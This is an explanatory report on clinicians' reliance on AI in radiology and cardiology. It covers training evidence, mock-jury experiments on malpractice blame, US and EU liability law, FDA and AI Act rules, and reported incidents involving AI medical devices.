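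Interviewees may also differ from their colleagues in their interest in AI. *From resistance to reliance*, a 2026 interview study at two Dutch and Swiss hospitals, had a much higher response rate than the surveys, with 18 of 23 invited radiologists taking part. But seven of the 18 had helped to train, test or develop algorithms, and those seven could probably explain the software's limits better than most of its users.

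### Does training help?

The Thai radiologists and AI experts both recommended training. Confidence scores are one example of why it is needed. One AI expert warned that a high score does not guarantee that the heatmap marks the right place. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong also cite a usability test of another chest X-ray tool, in which radiologists were unsure how to interpret its confidence values and asked which levels were clinically meaningful. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong propose, but have not tested, a course on what the software detects, its common false alarms, its sensitivity and specificity, and when to check its output further.

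In surveys, clinicians with AI training consistently report greater familiarity with AI and more trust in it. In Italy, 19% of untrained cardiologists reported good or high familiarity, compared with 44% of those who had trained once and 77% of those who had trained several times. In France, the odds of high trust in diagnostic AI were nearly six times as high among trained respondents, though only 57 people had training and the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 25. Bouali and colleagues' survey did not test whether the trust was justified, so it can't support their suggestion that education helps clinicians understand AI's limits. People who already liked AI may also have been more likely to seek training.

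The radiation oncology test provides better evidence because it measured knowledge. People with any training, even self-study, scored higher than those with none, and people who had attended workshops did about as well as those with a certificate or degree. But Malone and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for profession. If physicists were more likely to have attended workshops, what they already knew could explain part of the difference.

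Neither the short videos tested by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues nor the 20-hour course that Sánchez describes provides evidence that training helps a reader reject wrong AI advice. The senior residents studied by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues resisted wrong estimates better than the juniors, but they had more training in radiology, not necessarily in AI. The researchers want larger studies at several hospitals to confirm the result.

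A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning radiologists to a course on one tool or to no course, then giving both groups a mixture of correct and wrong advice from that tool. The mixture matters because a course that only made radiologists suspicious would lead them to reject more of the correct advice as well as more of the wrong advice. The researchers could repeat the test some months later to see whether the effect lasted.

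One AI expert in the Thai interviews wanted training every time a hospital installs new software. Updates that change a tool's scores or recall rate may also require training.

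## Mock-jury experiments on who is blamed

When a missed diagnosis leads to a lawsuit, jurors without medical training may have to decide how the radiologist should have interpreted an AI output. They probably know even less than the radiologist about how often the software is wrong. Researchers study jurors' reactions with mock juries, in which members of the public read about an invented lawsuit and decide whether the doctor was at fault.

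### Why researchers invent the lawsuits

Few malpractice claims reach a verdict. Wong, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15*, reviewed 6,779 closed US claims. Patients dropped or courts dismissed 65.9% of them, and another 22.8% were settled, usually out of public view, leaving about one in nine. Trials also take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that there are few precedents on AI and malpractice in radiology. Mock-jury experiments use invented cases instead, which also let researchers change one fact, such as what the AI found, and keep everything else the same.

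Hindsight is a particular problem for radiologists because the scan stays on file. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes a study of US malpractice payments in which 71.3% of radiology cases involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, said that jurors find it hard to excuse a miss once someone has pointed out the abnormality and they can see it themselves. If an AI flagged the abnormality, the patient's lawyer can add that the software alerted the radiologist at the time.

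### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Of the 1,334 US adults they recruited, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a missed lung cancer that led to the patient's death.

Each person read one of five versions of the case and answered a single question, which Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, reproduce: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering "no" counted as siding against the radiologist. In two versions, participants also learned one of the AI's error rates, either the false discovery rate (FDR, the share of its positive calls that are wrong) or the false omission rate (FOR,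 the share of its negative calls that miss disease). The table gives the results reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Against the radiologist, brain bleed | Against the radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, FOR of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
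| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, FDR of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI found the abnormality the radiologist had missed, the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed (p = 0.01) and 14 points higher for the cancer (p = 0.04) than in the version without AI. When the AI missed it too, the share was only six points lower for the bleed and two for the cancer, differences that could easily be due to chance. Xi and Shroff, who give the p-value for the cancer case, mistakenly attribute the 65.2% figure to the group in which the AI agreed with the radiologist.

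Jurors have some reason to judge a radiologist more harshly when the AI correctly flagged an abnormality, because she called the scan normal despite the warning. But when a good program misses the abnormality too, that suggests it was hard to see, and participants made little allowance for this. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". That belief would explain the penalty for overruling a correct AI, but it should also have made participants readily forgive a radiologist for missing what the AI missed.

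### What the error rates told the jurors

Telling mock jurors the AI's error rate clearly helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. The share who sided against her fell by 24 percentage points when the AI had found the bleed and by 16 when it had missed it. In the cancer case, the share fell by only six and seven points. With about 136 people reading each version, differences that small could be due to chance.

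The researchers think that any error rate reminds jurors that AI is imperfect, which makes them more forgiving of human mistakes. Jurors could also have taken the 1% FOR to mean that the AI was rarely wrong when it cleared a scan, so this bleed must have been unusually hard to find. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some jurors that the FOR is 10%. The higher rate should help the radiologist more if reminders of imperfection matter most, but less if jurors are judging how hard the bleed was to see.

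The effect of the 50% FDR is more troubling. If half of the AI's positive calls are wrong, a flagged scan has a 50% chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a very strong reason to look again. The radiologist's own negative reading would lower that chance, but probably not to a level she could ignore. Some participants may have taken "wrong half the time" to mean that the flag was worthless. That misunderstanding could help the radiologist even more in breast screening, where the FDR is typically above 90%.

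### Reading the scan before and after the flag

In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues then tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects how jurors judge her. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

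In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI flag. In the other, she read it first without AI and then with the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided against the radiologist who read once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) for the one who read twice (p = 0.0002). Penn State describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient, but the correct figure is 41%.

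Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, notes that 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for the earlier version of the case without AI. Reading twice may therefore remove most of the penalty for overruling a correct AI, although the two figures come from separate experiments. The radiologist overruled the AI in both the single-reading and double-reading versions, so the difference between them can't be explained by Carey's suggestion that a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine.

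Participants may have judged the second radiologist more leniently because she read the scan twice or because she formed an opinion before seeing the AI output. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since she did both. A third version, in which she reads the scan twice but only after seeing the AI output, would help separate them.

A routine that satisfies jurors may not protect patients. In the Milan mammography experiment, deciding before seeing the AI's advice gave radiologists little protection. Reading twice also takes longer, and Bernstein told AJMC that each practice has to weigh that time against the legal risk. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading helps the radiologist's defence when the AI also misses the abnormality.

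Virtual Radiologic, a US company, limits the second reading to disputed cases. Its chief medical officer, Ben Strong, told Carey that it runs the AI only after a radiologist has signed the report. If the AI disagrees with the report, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back to the first, who decides whether to correct the report. Jurors might approve of this extra check. But if the second radiologist agreed with the AI and the first still refused to change the report, the first would probably be harder to defend.

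### Doctors who reject treatment advice

Jurors may also judge doctors by whether they follow an AI's treatment advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the medical experts appointed by German courts, whose opinion is often decisive.

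Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

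| Dose given | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, every group gave the doctor a higher rating when the AI had recommended it, and four of the six differences were statistically significant. The effect was modest, at less than one point on the scale. Still, it suggests that physicians, like jurors, may judge a colleague more harshly for overruling an AI.

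The experiment involved choosing a dose, which differs from reading a scan, and it collected ratings rather than verdicts. It also had no version without AI, so it can't show whether following the advice protects a doctor, rejecting it counts against her, or both.

### The incentive to agree with the AI

Suppose a radiologist has examined a flagged scan and thinks the chance of a bleed is only 2%. Among 50 such patients, one has a bleed. If she overrules all 50 flags, she spares 49 people an unnecessary test but misses one bleed that the AI is on record as having flagged. Baird says in Penn State's account, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." If she orders another test for all 50, she avoids that risk, but patients and insurers bear the cost.

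The incentive is one-sided, because participants gave the radiologist no clear credit for agreeing with an AI that had missed the abnormality. A radiologist who thought only about juries would follow the AI's flags but search unflagged scans as carefully as before, so she would order more tests and raise more false alarms.

Using AI could still reduce a radiologist's overall legal risk. Suppose that radiologists working without AI would miss 100 bleeds. An AI flags 80 of them, and the radiologists overrule ten of these flags. They now miss 30 bleeds, 20 of which the AI also missed. If every miss went to trial and the mock jurors' percentages were the chances of losing, the radiologists would lose about 56 cases without AI and 17 with it. They would lose more cases with AI only if they overruled more than 63 of the 80 correct flags.

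### Do radiologists defer for legal reasons?

There is little direct evidence that AI makes doctors practice more defensively. In the lung cancer experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, false alarms were slightly more common when radiologists believed the hospital would keep the AI result, but the experiment was very small. Sánchez calls the claim that AI leads to more defensive testing an untested hypothesis.

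In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one of ten physicians feared having to explain later which guidelines had justified rejecting an AI's recommendation. But all ten were also concerned that relying on AI without thinking critically could be negligent. Legal fears could therefore make a doctor either more or less likely to follow an AI's recommendation.

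In the economic model from *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they worry about being liable themselves. They may use it too much when liability is large, because greater liability also gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to make the AI accurate.

Fear of lawsuits may also help explain why radiologists in the US clot study rejected fewer flags over time, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did not measure it. Researchers could test this by comparing how often radiologists reject the same product's flags in US states with stricter and looser malpractice laws. If fear of lawsuits matters, radiologists should reject fewer flags and order more follow-up tests where legal risk is greater.

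### From a written case to a courtroom

The percentages in these experiments don't predict how often radiologists would lose real lawsuits. Participants read a short description, knew from the start that the radiologist had been wrong, and didn't see the scan. The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages, but they could also change in court. If jurors could see an obvious bleed on the scan, for example, the AI's flag might add little to the case against the radiologist.

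Participants in the *Nature Health* study read only a brief explanation of the duty of care, which requires the skill "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances". They did not hear full instructions from a judge or any expert witnesses. In a real trial, an expert for the radiologist could explain the AI's error rates, and the patient's expert could explain why even an imperfect flag deserved attention. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer, who worked on both treatment experiments, says that expert testimony and the dynamic among jurors influence liability.

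Participants also answered alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and deliberation could make the effect of AI larger or smaller. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from people like those in the brain bleed experiment, a majority would initially side against the radiologist in about 56% of juries when no AI was used and 92% when the AI had found the bleed. If the initial majority usually prevailed, the 17-point difference between individuals would become a 36-point difference between juries. But discussion could also reduce the difference by raising objections that people hadn't thought of on their own.

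The question about duty of care also concerned only the radiologist, so participants couldn't assign part of the blame to the hospital or the manufacturer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gave 199 US adults more parties to blame in two scenarios outside medicine. About a third put some of the blame on the AI. After learning that an AI can't legally be at fault, they often moved that blame to the victim or the person using the AI. If jurors in a medical case did the same, they could shift blame from the software to the radiologist.

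Both radiology experiments used only US adults, and neither involved a cardiologist. A cardiologist who ignores a correct AI-ECG alert could argue that no human can see the disease in the tracing, a defense rarely available to a radiologist who missed a visible bleed. But the patient's lawyer could reply that this is why the cardiologist should have ordered an echocardiogram. Nobody appears to have tested which argument jurors would find more convincing.

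## Law, professional rules and reported cases

A court applies legal rules to evidence from both sides, whereas mock jurors decide from a short written story. Suppose a 60-year-old man hits his head and has a CT scan. The hospital's AI does not flag the scan, the radiologist reports no bleeding, and an emergency doctor gives him a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. The scan did show a small bleed, which grows overnight and leaves him disabled. He could sue the radiologist, the hospital and the software's manufacturer, but he would have to prove something different against each.

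### The claim against the radiologist

Malpractice law in the United States is mainly state law. It holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), and no federal statute provides for sharing that responsibility with an AI system.

The patient must prove that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach harmed him. She took on the duty by reading his scan. She breached it if she fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances. Both sides normally call other radiologists as expert witnesses on whether she met that standard.

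The lack of an AI flag does not excuse a radiologist who misses a bleed. Triage software is normally not meant for diagnosis, so if she took the missing flag as a negative result, she misused the software. Her lawyer could still present the AI's miss as evidence that the bleed was hard to see, and that evidence would be stronger if the software rarely misses obvious bleeds.

The words "in the same circumstances" may be difficult to apply. In the Nottingham mammography experiment, even experienced readers overlooked more cancers when the software they were using had missed them. A defence expert could therefore argue that most competent readers would have made the same mistake with the same software. The patient's expert could reply that the standard concerns what radiologists should do, and that a competent radiologist guards against a known effect. No court appears to have ruled on this.

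Causation can defeat a claim even when the error is obvious. The patient normally has to show that correct care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If a correct report would have prevented disability in only 40 of 100 similar patients, the claim would normally fail. Some states compensate patients for the lost chance, here typically with about 40% of the full damages.

### The claims against the hospital and the manufacturer

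A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, but many American radiologists work for independent practices. In that case, the patient may argue that the hospital presented the radiologist as its own. The defendants in a Georgia lawsuit over an allegedly misread CT scan include a hospital and two companies, Direct Radiology and Vesta Telemedicine (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care*).

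The hospital may also have been negligent itself, for example by installing the AI without testing it on its own scanners or by ignoring complaints after an update. The patient would have to show that a proper check would have changed the outcome. That is hard if the radiologist was supposed to examine every scan carefully regardless of the AI.

To win a claim against the manufacturer, the patient would have to show that the software was defective or came with inadequate warnings. A single missed bleed doesn't prove either, because a program with 95% sensitivity misses five bleeds in every 100 even when it works as designed. Many states also expect the patient to describe a reasonable alternative design. He could propose a lower threshold for flagging scans, which might have caught his bleed but would have produced more false alarms for other patients.

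Several legal doctrines make claims against the software's manufacturer harder to win. US courts disagree about whether software counts as a "product". Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, even if the patient never hears the warning. The manufacturer can also argue that the radiologist's reading, not the software, caused the harm.

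Federal law can block claims against device makers, but probably not most claims over radiology AI. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that the FDA cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. The FDA clears most radiology AI this way, so its makers usually lack the protection that *Riegel* provides.

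Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the mock-jury experiments, told AJMC that software companies typically have little exposure in such cases, "leaving individual practitioners in hospitals holding the bag". He expects the companies to become even better at protecting themselves from liability. They can do this through their purchase contracts with hospitals.

### When the AI was right

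If the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed the flag, the manufacturer has a much stronger defence, because its product worked. The patient might still claim that the display was confusing, or that radiologists had learned to ignore the flags because of constant false alarms, but he would need evidence that this affected how his scan was read.

When a radiologist dismisses an AI flag that turns out to be correct, the case against her is easier to explain to a jury, and mock jurors did judge her more harshly. But overruling an AI is not negligent in itself. It depends on whether a competent radiologist could reasonably have dismissed that flag, given what the scan showed and how often such flags are wrong. In breast screening, a radiologist who never dismissed a flag would recall far too many healthy women. Dismissing a flag for a suspected brain bleed calls for more caution,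 because a missed bleed can do damage within hours.

If a cardiologist ignores an AI-ECG alert, the question is whether she should have ordered an echocardiogram, given the alert's yield, the patient's symptoms and what other cardiologists do.

Courts usually let medical custom set the standard of care, but not always. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient a simple, harmless glaucoma test, although their profession did not routinely test patients her age. Few courts have followed that decision. Still, a patient's lawyer could use the same reasoning to argue that a doctor should have ordered an echocardiogram after an AI alert, or eventually that a hospital should have been using AI. One Stockholm physician interviewed by Allgårdh and colleagues thought doctors would have an ethical obligation to use AI-ECG if research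 conclusively showed that it was better for patients.

### What the FDA requires

The FDA's rules affect what evidence and information exist about a tool, although the FDA does not decide who compensates a patient. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and reissued it on 29 January. The revised guidance replaced a 2022 version that had attracted criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The guidance explains how the FDA interprets the law and is not binding.

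Software must meet four criteria to be exempt:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as an ECG waveform.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

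According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program fails the first criterion if it measures a structure on a scan, looks for a nodule or detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Almost all the tools that radiologists and cardiologists use to read scans and tracings therefore remain regulated devices.

The fourth criterion thus applies only to software that seeks the exemption. A program that suggests asthma drugs can avoid regulation only if it lets the doctor check its reasoning. An AI-ECG alert whose reasoning no cardiologist can check may still go on sale if the FDA accepts the evidence that it works, so patients depend on the quality of the FDA's review.

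There are reasons to worry about that review. Reuters pointed out in a February 2026 special report, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, that most AI devices do not have to be tested on patients before sale. Manufacturers can instead compare them with earlier devices, including ones without AI. About 15 of the 40 scientists in the FDA unit that assessed AI for imaging left or lost their jobs in 2025, according to current and former staff. A government spokesperson told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products.

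For exempt software, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the intended patients, the required inputs, the method, the data it is based on and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the output alert the doctor to missing or unexpected patient data. Some of the Thai radiologists interviewed about chest X-ray AI wanted this kind of information, but image-reading tools like theirs do not qualify for the exemption.

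The exemption also affects software that drafts reports. In the text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA gives the example of a program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a summary with a recommended diagnosis. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if a professional reviews and finalises the text. If the program also analyses the image, the rules apply in full.

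The FDA treats a summary of a cleared AI's output, such as the computer-aided detection (CAD) summary "twelve CAD annotations are present", as ordinary medical information. A second program could therefore use that summary to recommend a next step and remain exempt if it met the other criteria. False marks from the first program could then influence the recommendation, even though the second program never analyses the image.

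In the guidance, the FDA also states its belief that automation bias increases when a doctor must act urgently, because she has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth criterion. The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence on urgency is limited, and time pressure had mixed effects in Aubreville's pathology experiment.

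### The EU's AI Act

If the man with the bleed lived in the European Union, his claims against the radiologist and the hospital would fall under national law, which varies considerably between countries. Sweden has a patient insurance scheme that compensates avoidable injuries without proof of negligence. In Germany, a patient normally has to prove that the doctor's error caused the injury, but if the error was gross, the doctor has to prove that it didn't. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, then withdrew it in 2025.

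The AI Act applies across the EU. Allgårdh and colleagues explain that software that uses AI to interpret ECGs counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Most software that helps diagnose disease from scans is also high-risk under this test.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the manufacturer of a high-risk system to supply instructions that help users interpret its output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. Under Article 14, the manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary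 competence, training, authority and support.

These duties match the problems readers have with AI quite closely, but hospitals and manufacturers don't have to meet them yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year for medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Manufacturer and hospital | Now, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
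| Informative instructions (Article 13) | Manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |
| Competent, trained overseers (Article 26) | Hospital | 2 August 2028 |

Many existing products may be exempt from these duties even then, because the high-risk rules will cover a system on the market before August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A radiologist could therefore use two similar programs in 2029, only one of which has to meet the new rules.

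The training duty originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The July regulation relaxed this duty on the grounds that a strict one did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, taking account of people's existing knowledge and the setting in which they use AI. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A hospital could probably comply by offering a good course, even if some of its radiologists still misread the scores.

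The rules on instructions and oversight may change again. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because product law already gives equal protection. Those articles cover the manufacturer's duties on instructions and design, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. Medical device law already requires instructions for use, so manufacturers will presumably argue that some of the new rules duplicate existing ones.

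### The revised Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes it easier to sue the manufacturer. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products, and is unclear about whether software counts as a product.

The new directive explicitly covers software and AI systems. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use could matter in the bleed case, because a manufacturer can foresee that a missing flag will reassure radiologists, regardless of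 the label.

A single missed bleed would still not prove that the software was defective. The patient would have a better case if the instructions gave a sensitivity of 95% but the software found only 65% of bleeds on his hospital's type of scanner. He would struggle to discover this alone, so the directive helps him in two ways.

A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered.

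The court must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove, and the patient shows that it is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and explains that a claimant need not describe how the AI's characteristics make the case hard to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

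The directive also limits the defence that the radiologist should have caught the mistake. If the defect and the radiologist's carelessness together caused the injury, the patient can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it under national law. A manufacturer in the United States would have a better chance of persuading a court that the radiologist alone was responsible.

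A hospital can also count as a manufacturer, because the directive covers organisations that develop products for their own use. A European hospital that wrote its own report-drafting software, as Northwestern Medicine did in Chicago, could be liable for defects in it.

The new product liability directive will apply for almost 20 months before the AI Act's main duties for medical devices do. During that time, a patient can rely on a breach of existing medical device law to establish a presumption of defectiveness, but not on a breach of Article 13 or 14 of the AI Act. The directive offers little to a patient whose radiologist overruled an AI that had correctly detected a bleed, because the patient would still have to identify a defect in the software.

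### What doctors' organisations want

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants manufacturers to bear more of the responsibility when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability in these cases. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

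Under AMA policy, AI tools in health care should be part of a physician-led team and "used at the direction of the treating physician", according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The policy also calls for rules on liability and documentation. Under another policy, the AMA will work with specialist societies, regulators and developers on standards for decision-support tools, so that physicians get information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust".

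Claiming authority over a tool while rejecting liability for its errors is awkward. A narrower shield would be easier to defend. It could protect radiologists who used the software as intended and read the scan properly, but not those who signed without looking. The insurance requirement also matters because, if manufacturers kept their present defences, a shield for doctors would leave some patients with nobody to sue. The AMA represents physicians, so it clearly has an interest in the outcome.

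The joint statement by Brady and colleagues for five radiology societies deals more with preventing harm than with compensation. It recommends assessing the risks of each kind of AI error, and a hospital that had done this and kept the results would also be better prepared for a lawsuit.

### Lawsuits and incident reports

No published ruling appears to have decided whether a radiologist or cardiologist was negligent for following or overruling an AI output. Most malpractice claims end before a verdict, so the parties may have settled some of these disputes privately.

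The best-documented lawsuits over a medical AI device concern surgery. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Two women who suffered strokes after such operations sued in Texas, alleging that the system's AI contributed to their injuries. One of the women alleges that Acclarent, the company selling the system, set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Both cases were ongoing when Reuters reported on them.

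The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during TruDi's first three years or so on the market. After the company added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. These reports are unconfirmed and do not establish the cause. The later period was longer, and surgeons may have used the system more often, so the rise does not by itself show that AI made the system more dangerous.

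The Texas cases show how hard it is for outsiders to assess such claims. Court orders protect some of the evidence, including the surgeon's own records. The surgeon had also been a paid consultant to Acclarent. In a radiology case, a patient's lawyer would similarly want to know who had tested the software and whether the manufacturer had paid them.

Few incident reports on imaging and heart devices are informative. Reuters found that the FDA received at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on its AI list. Only 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. In one, someone complained that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, mislabelled fetal structures and matched them with the wrong body parts. The report described no patient harm, and Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report did not indicate a safety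 issue.

The closest example to AI-ECG involves implanted heart monitors from Medtronic, whose AI is meant to reduce false alerts. There were at least 16 reports that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to "user confusion" and problems with the data display, but declined to explain each case fully. If Medtronic is right, several clinicians or patients misunderstood the displayed data and wrongly concluded that the device had missed a rhythm. Better design or training might have prevented these misunderstandings.

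*General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the FDA's reporting system was insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. One likely reason is that someone has to attribute an error to the device before reporting it. If an AI and a radiologist both miss a bleed, the hospital will probably record that the radiologist misread the scan. A lack of reports about missed findings is therefore poor evidence that AI rarely causes them.

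Recalls of AI devices are another sign of problems, though a recall can concern a minor fault and need not involve the AI. Reuters cites a study that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

### Blame, knowledge and control

Even when the law clearly holds a radiologist responsible for a mistake that AI software encouraged, blaming her can seem unfair. People usually blame someone for harm only if she knew, or should have known, about the risk and could have acted differently. A radiologist may not know how the AI reached its result or when it tends to fail. She probably didn't choose the product, set its threshold or decide how many scans she has to read in an hour.

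Allgårdh and colleagues raise a related problem with AI-ECG. If neither doctors nor developers can explain an output or tell whether it was wrong, it is unclear who is responsible when a patient is harmed. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Not understanding the software is a weak excuse for missing the bleed, because the radiologist had the scan in front of her and could look for blood herself. It is a much stronger excuse when an AI-ECG wrongly reports a low risk of heart failure, because the cardiologist cannot check that result on the tracing. Even then, she may deserve blame if the patient had obvious symptoms and she decided against an echocardiogram because of the AI result.

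A radiologist who never asks about her tool's error rate is partly to blame for not knowing it. But she can't find out what neither the manufacturer nor the hospital has measured, such as the low scores for Philips images in the Swiss screening programme.

Control is harder to judge. A radiologist can always disagree with the software, but the experiments with wrong advice show that it can influence even experienced readers who are trying to be accurate. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that too much responsibility shifts to the human operator because people see her as controlling the technology. They found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

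The patient may still be entitled to compensation. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake, and a manufacturer for a defective product, without being to blame. A radiologist who signs a report may also be answerable for it, meaning that she must explain and correct an error even if she does not deserve blame for it.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

Making the clinician responsible is simple. The patient knows whom to sue, and the clinician already has insurance and a strong reason to examine the scan herself. US law is close to this now. But she cannot prevent every error. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year will see about 35 cancers, too few for her to notice if the AI performs worse on one type of machine. If she is liable for the AI's failures, the people who could fix them have less reason to do so.

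Hospitals and manufacturers are better placed to detect such patterns. A manufacturer can compare results from many hospitals, and a hospital can test the software on its own scans before using it. Both can spread the cost of compensation over many patients. But if they bore all the liability, radiologists might have less reason to look carefully, and manufacturers might withdraw useful products or charge much more for them. It would be odd to make a manufacturer pay when its software found a bleed that the radiologist dismissed.

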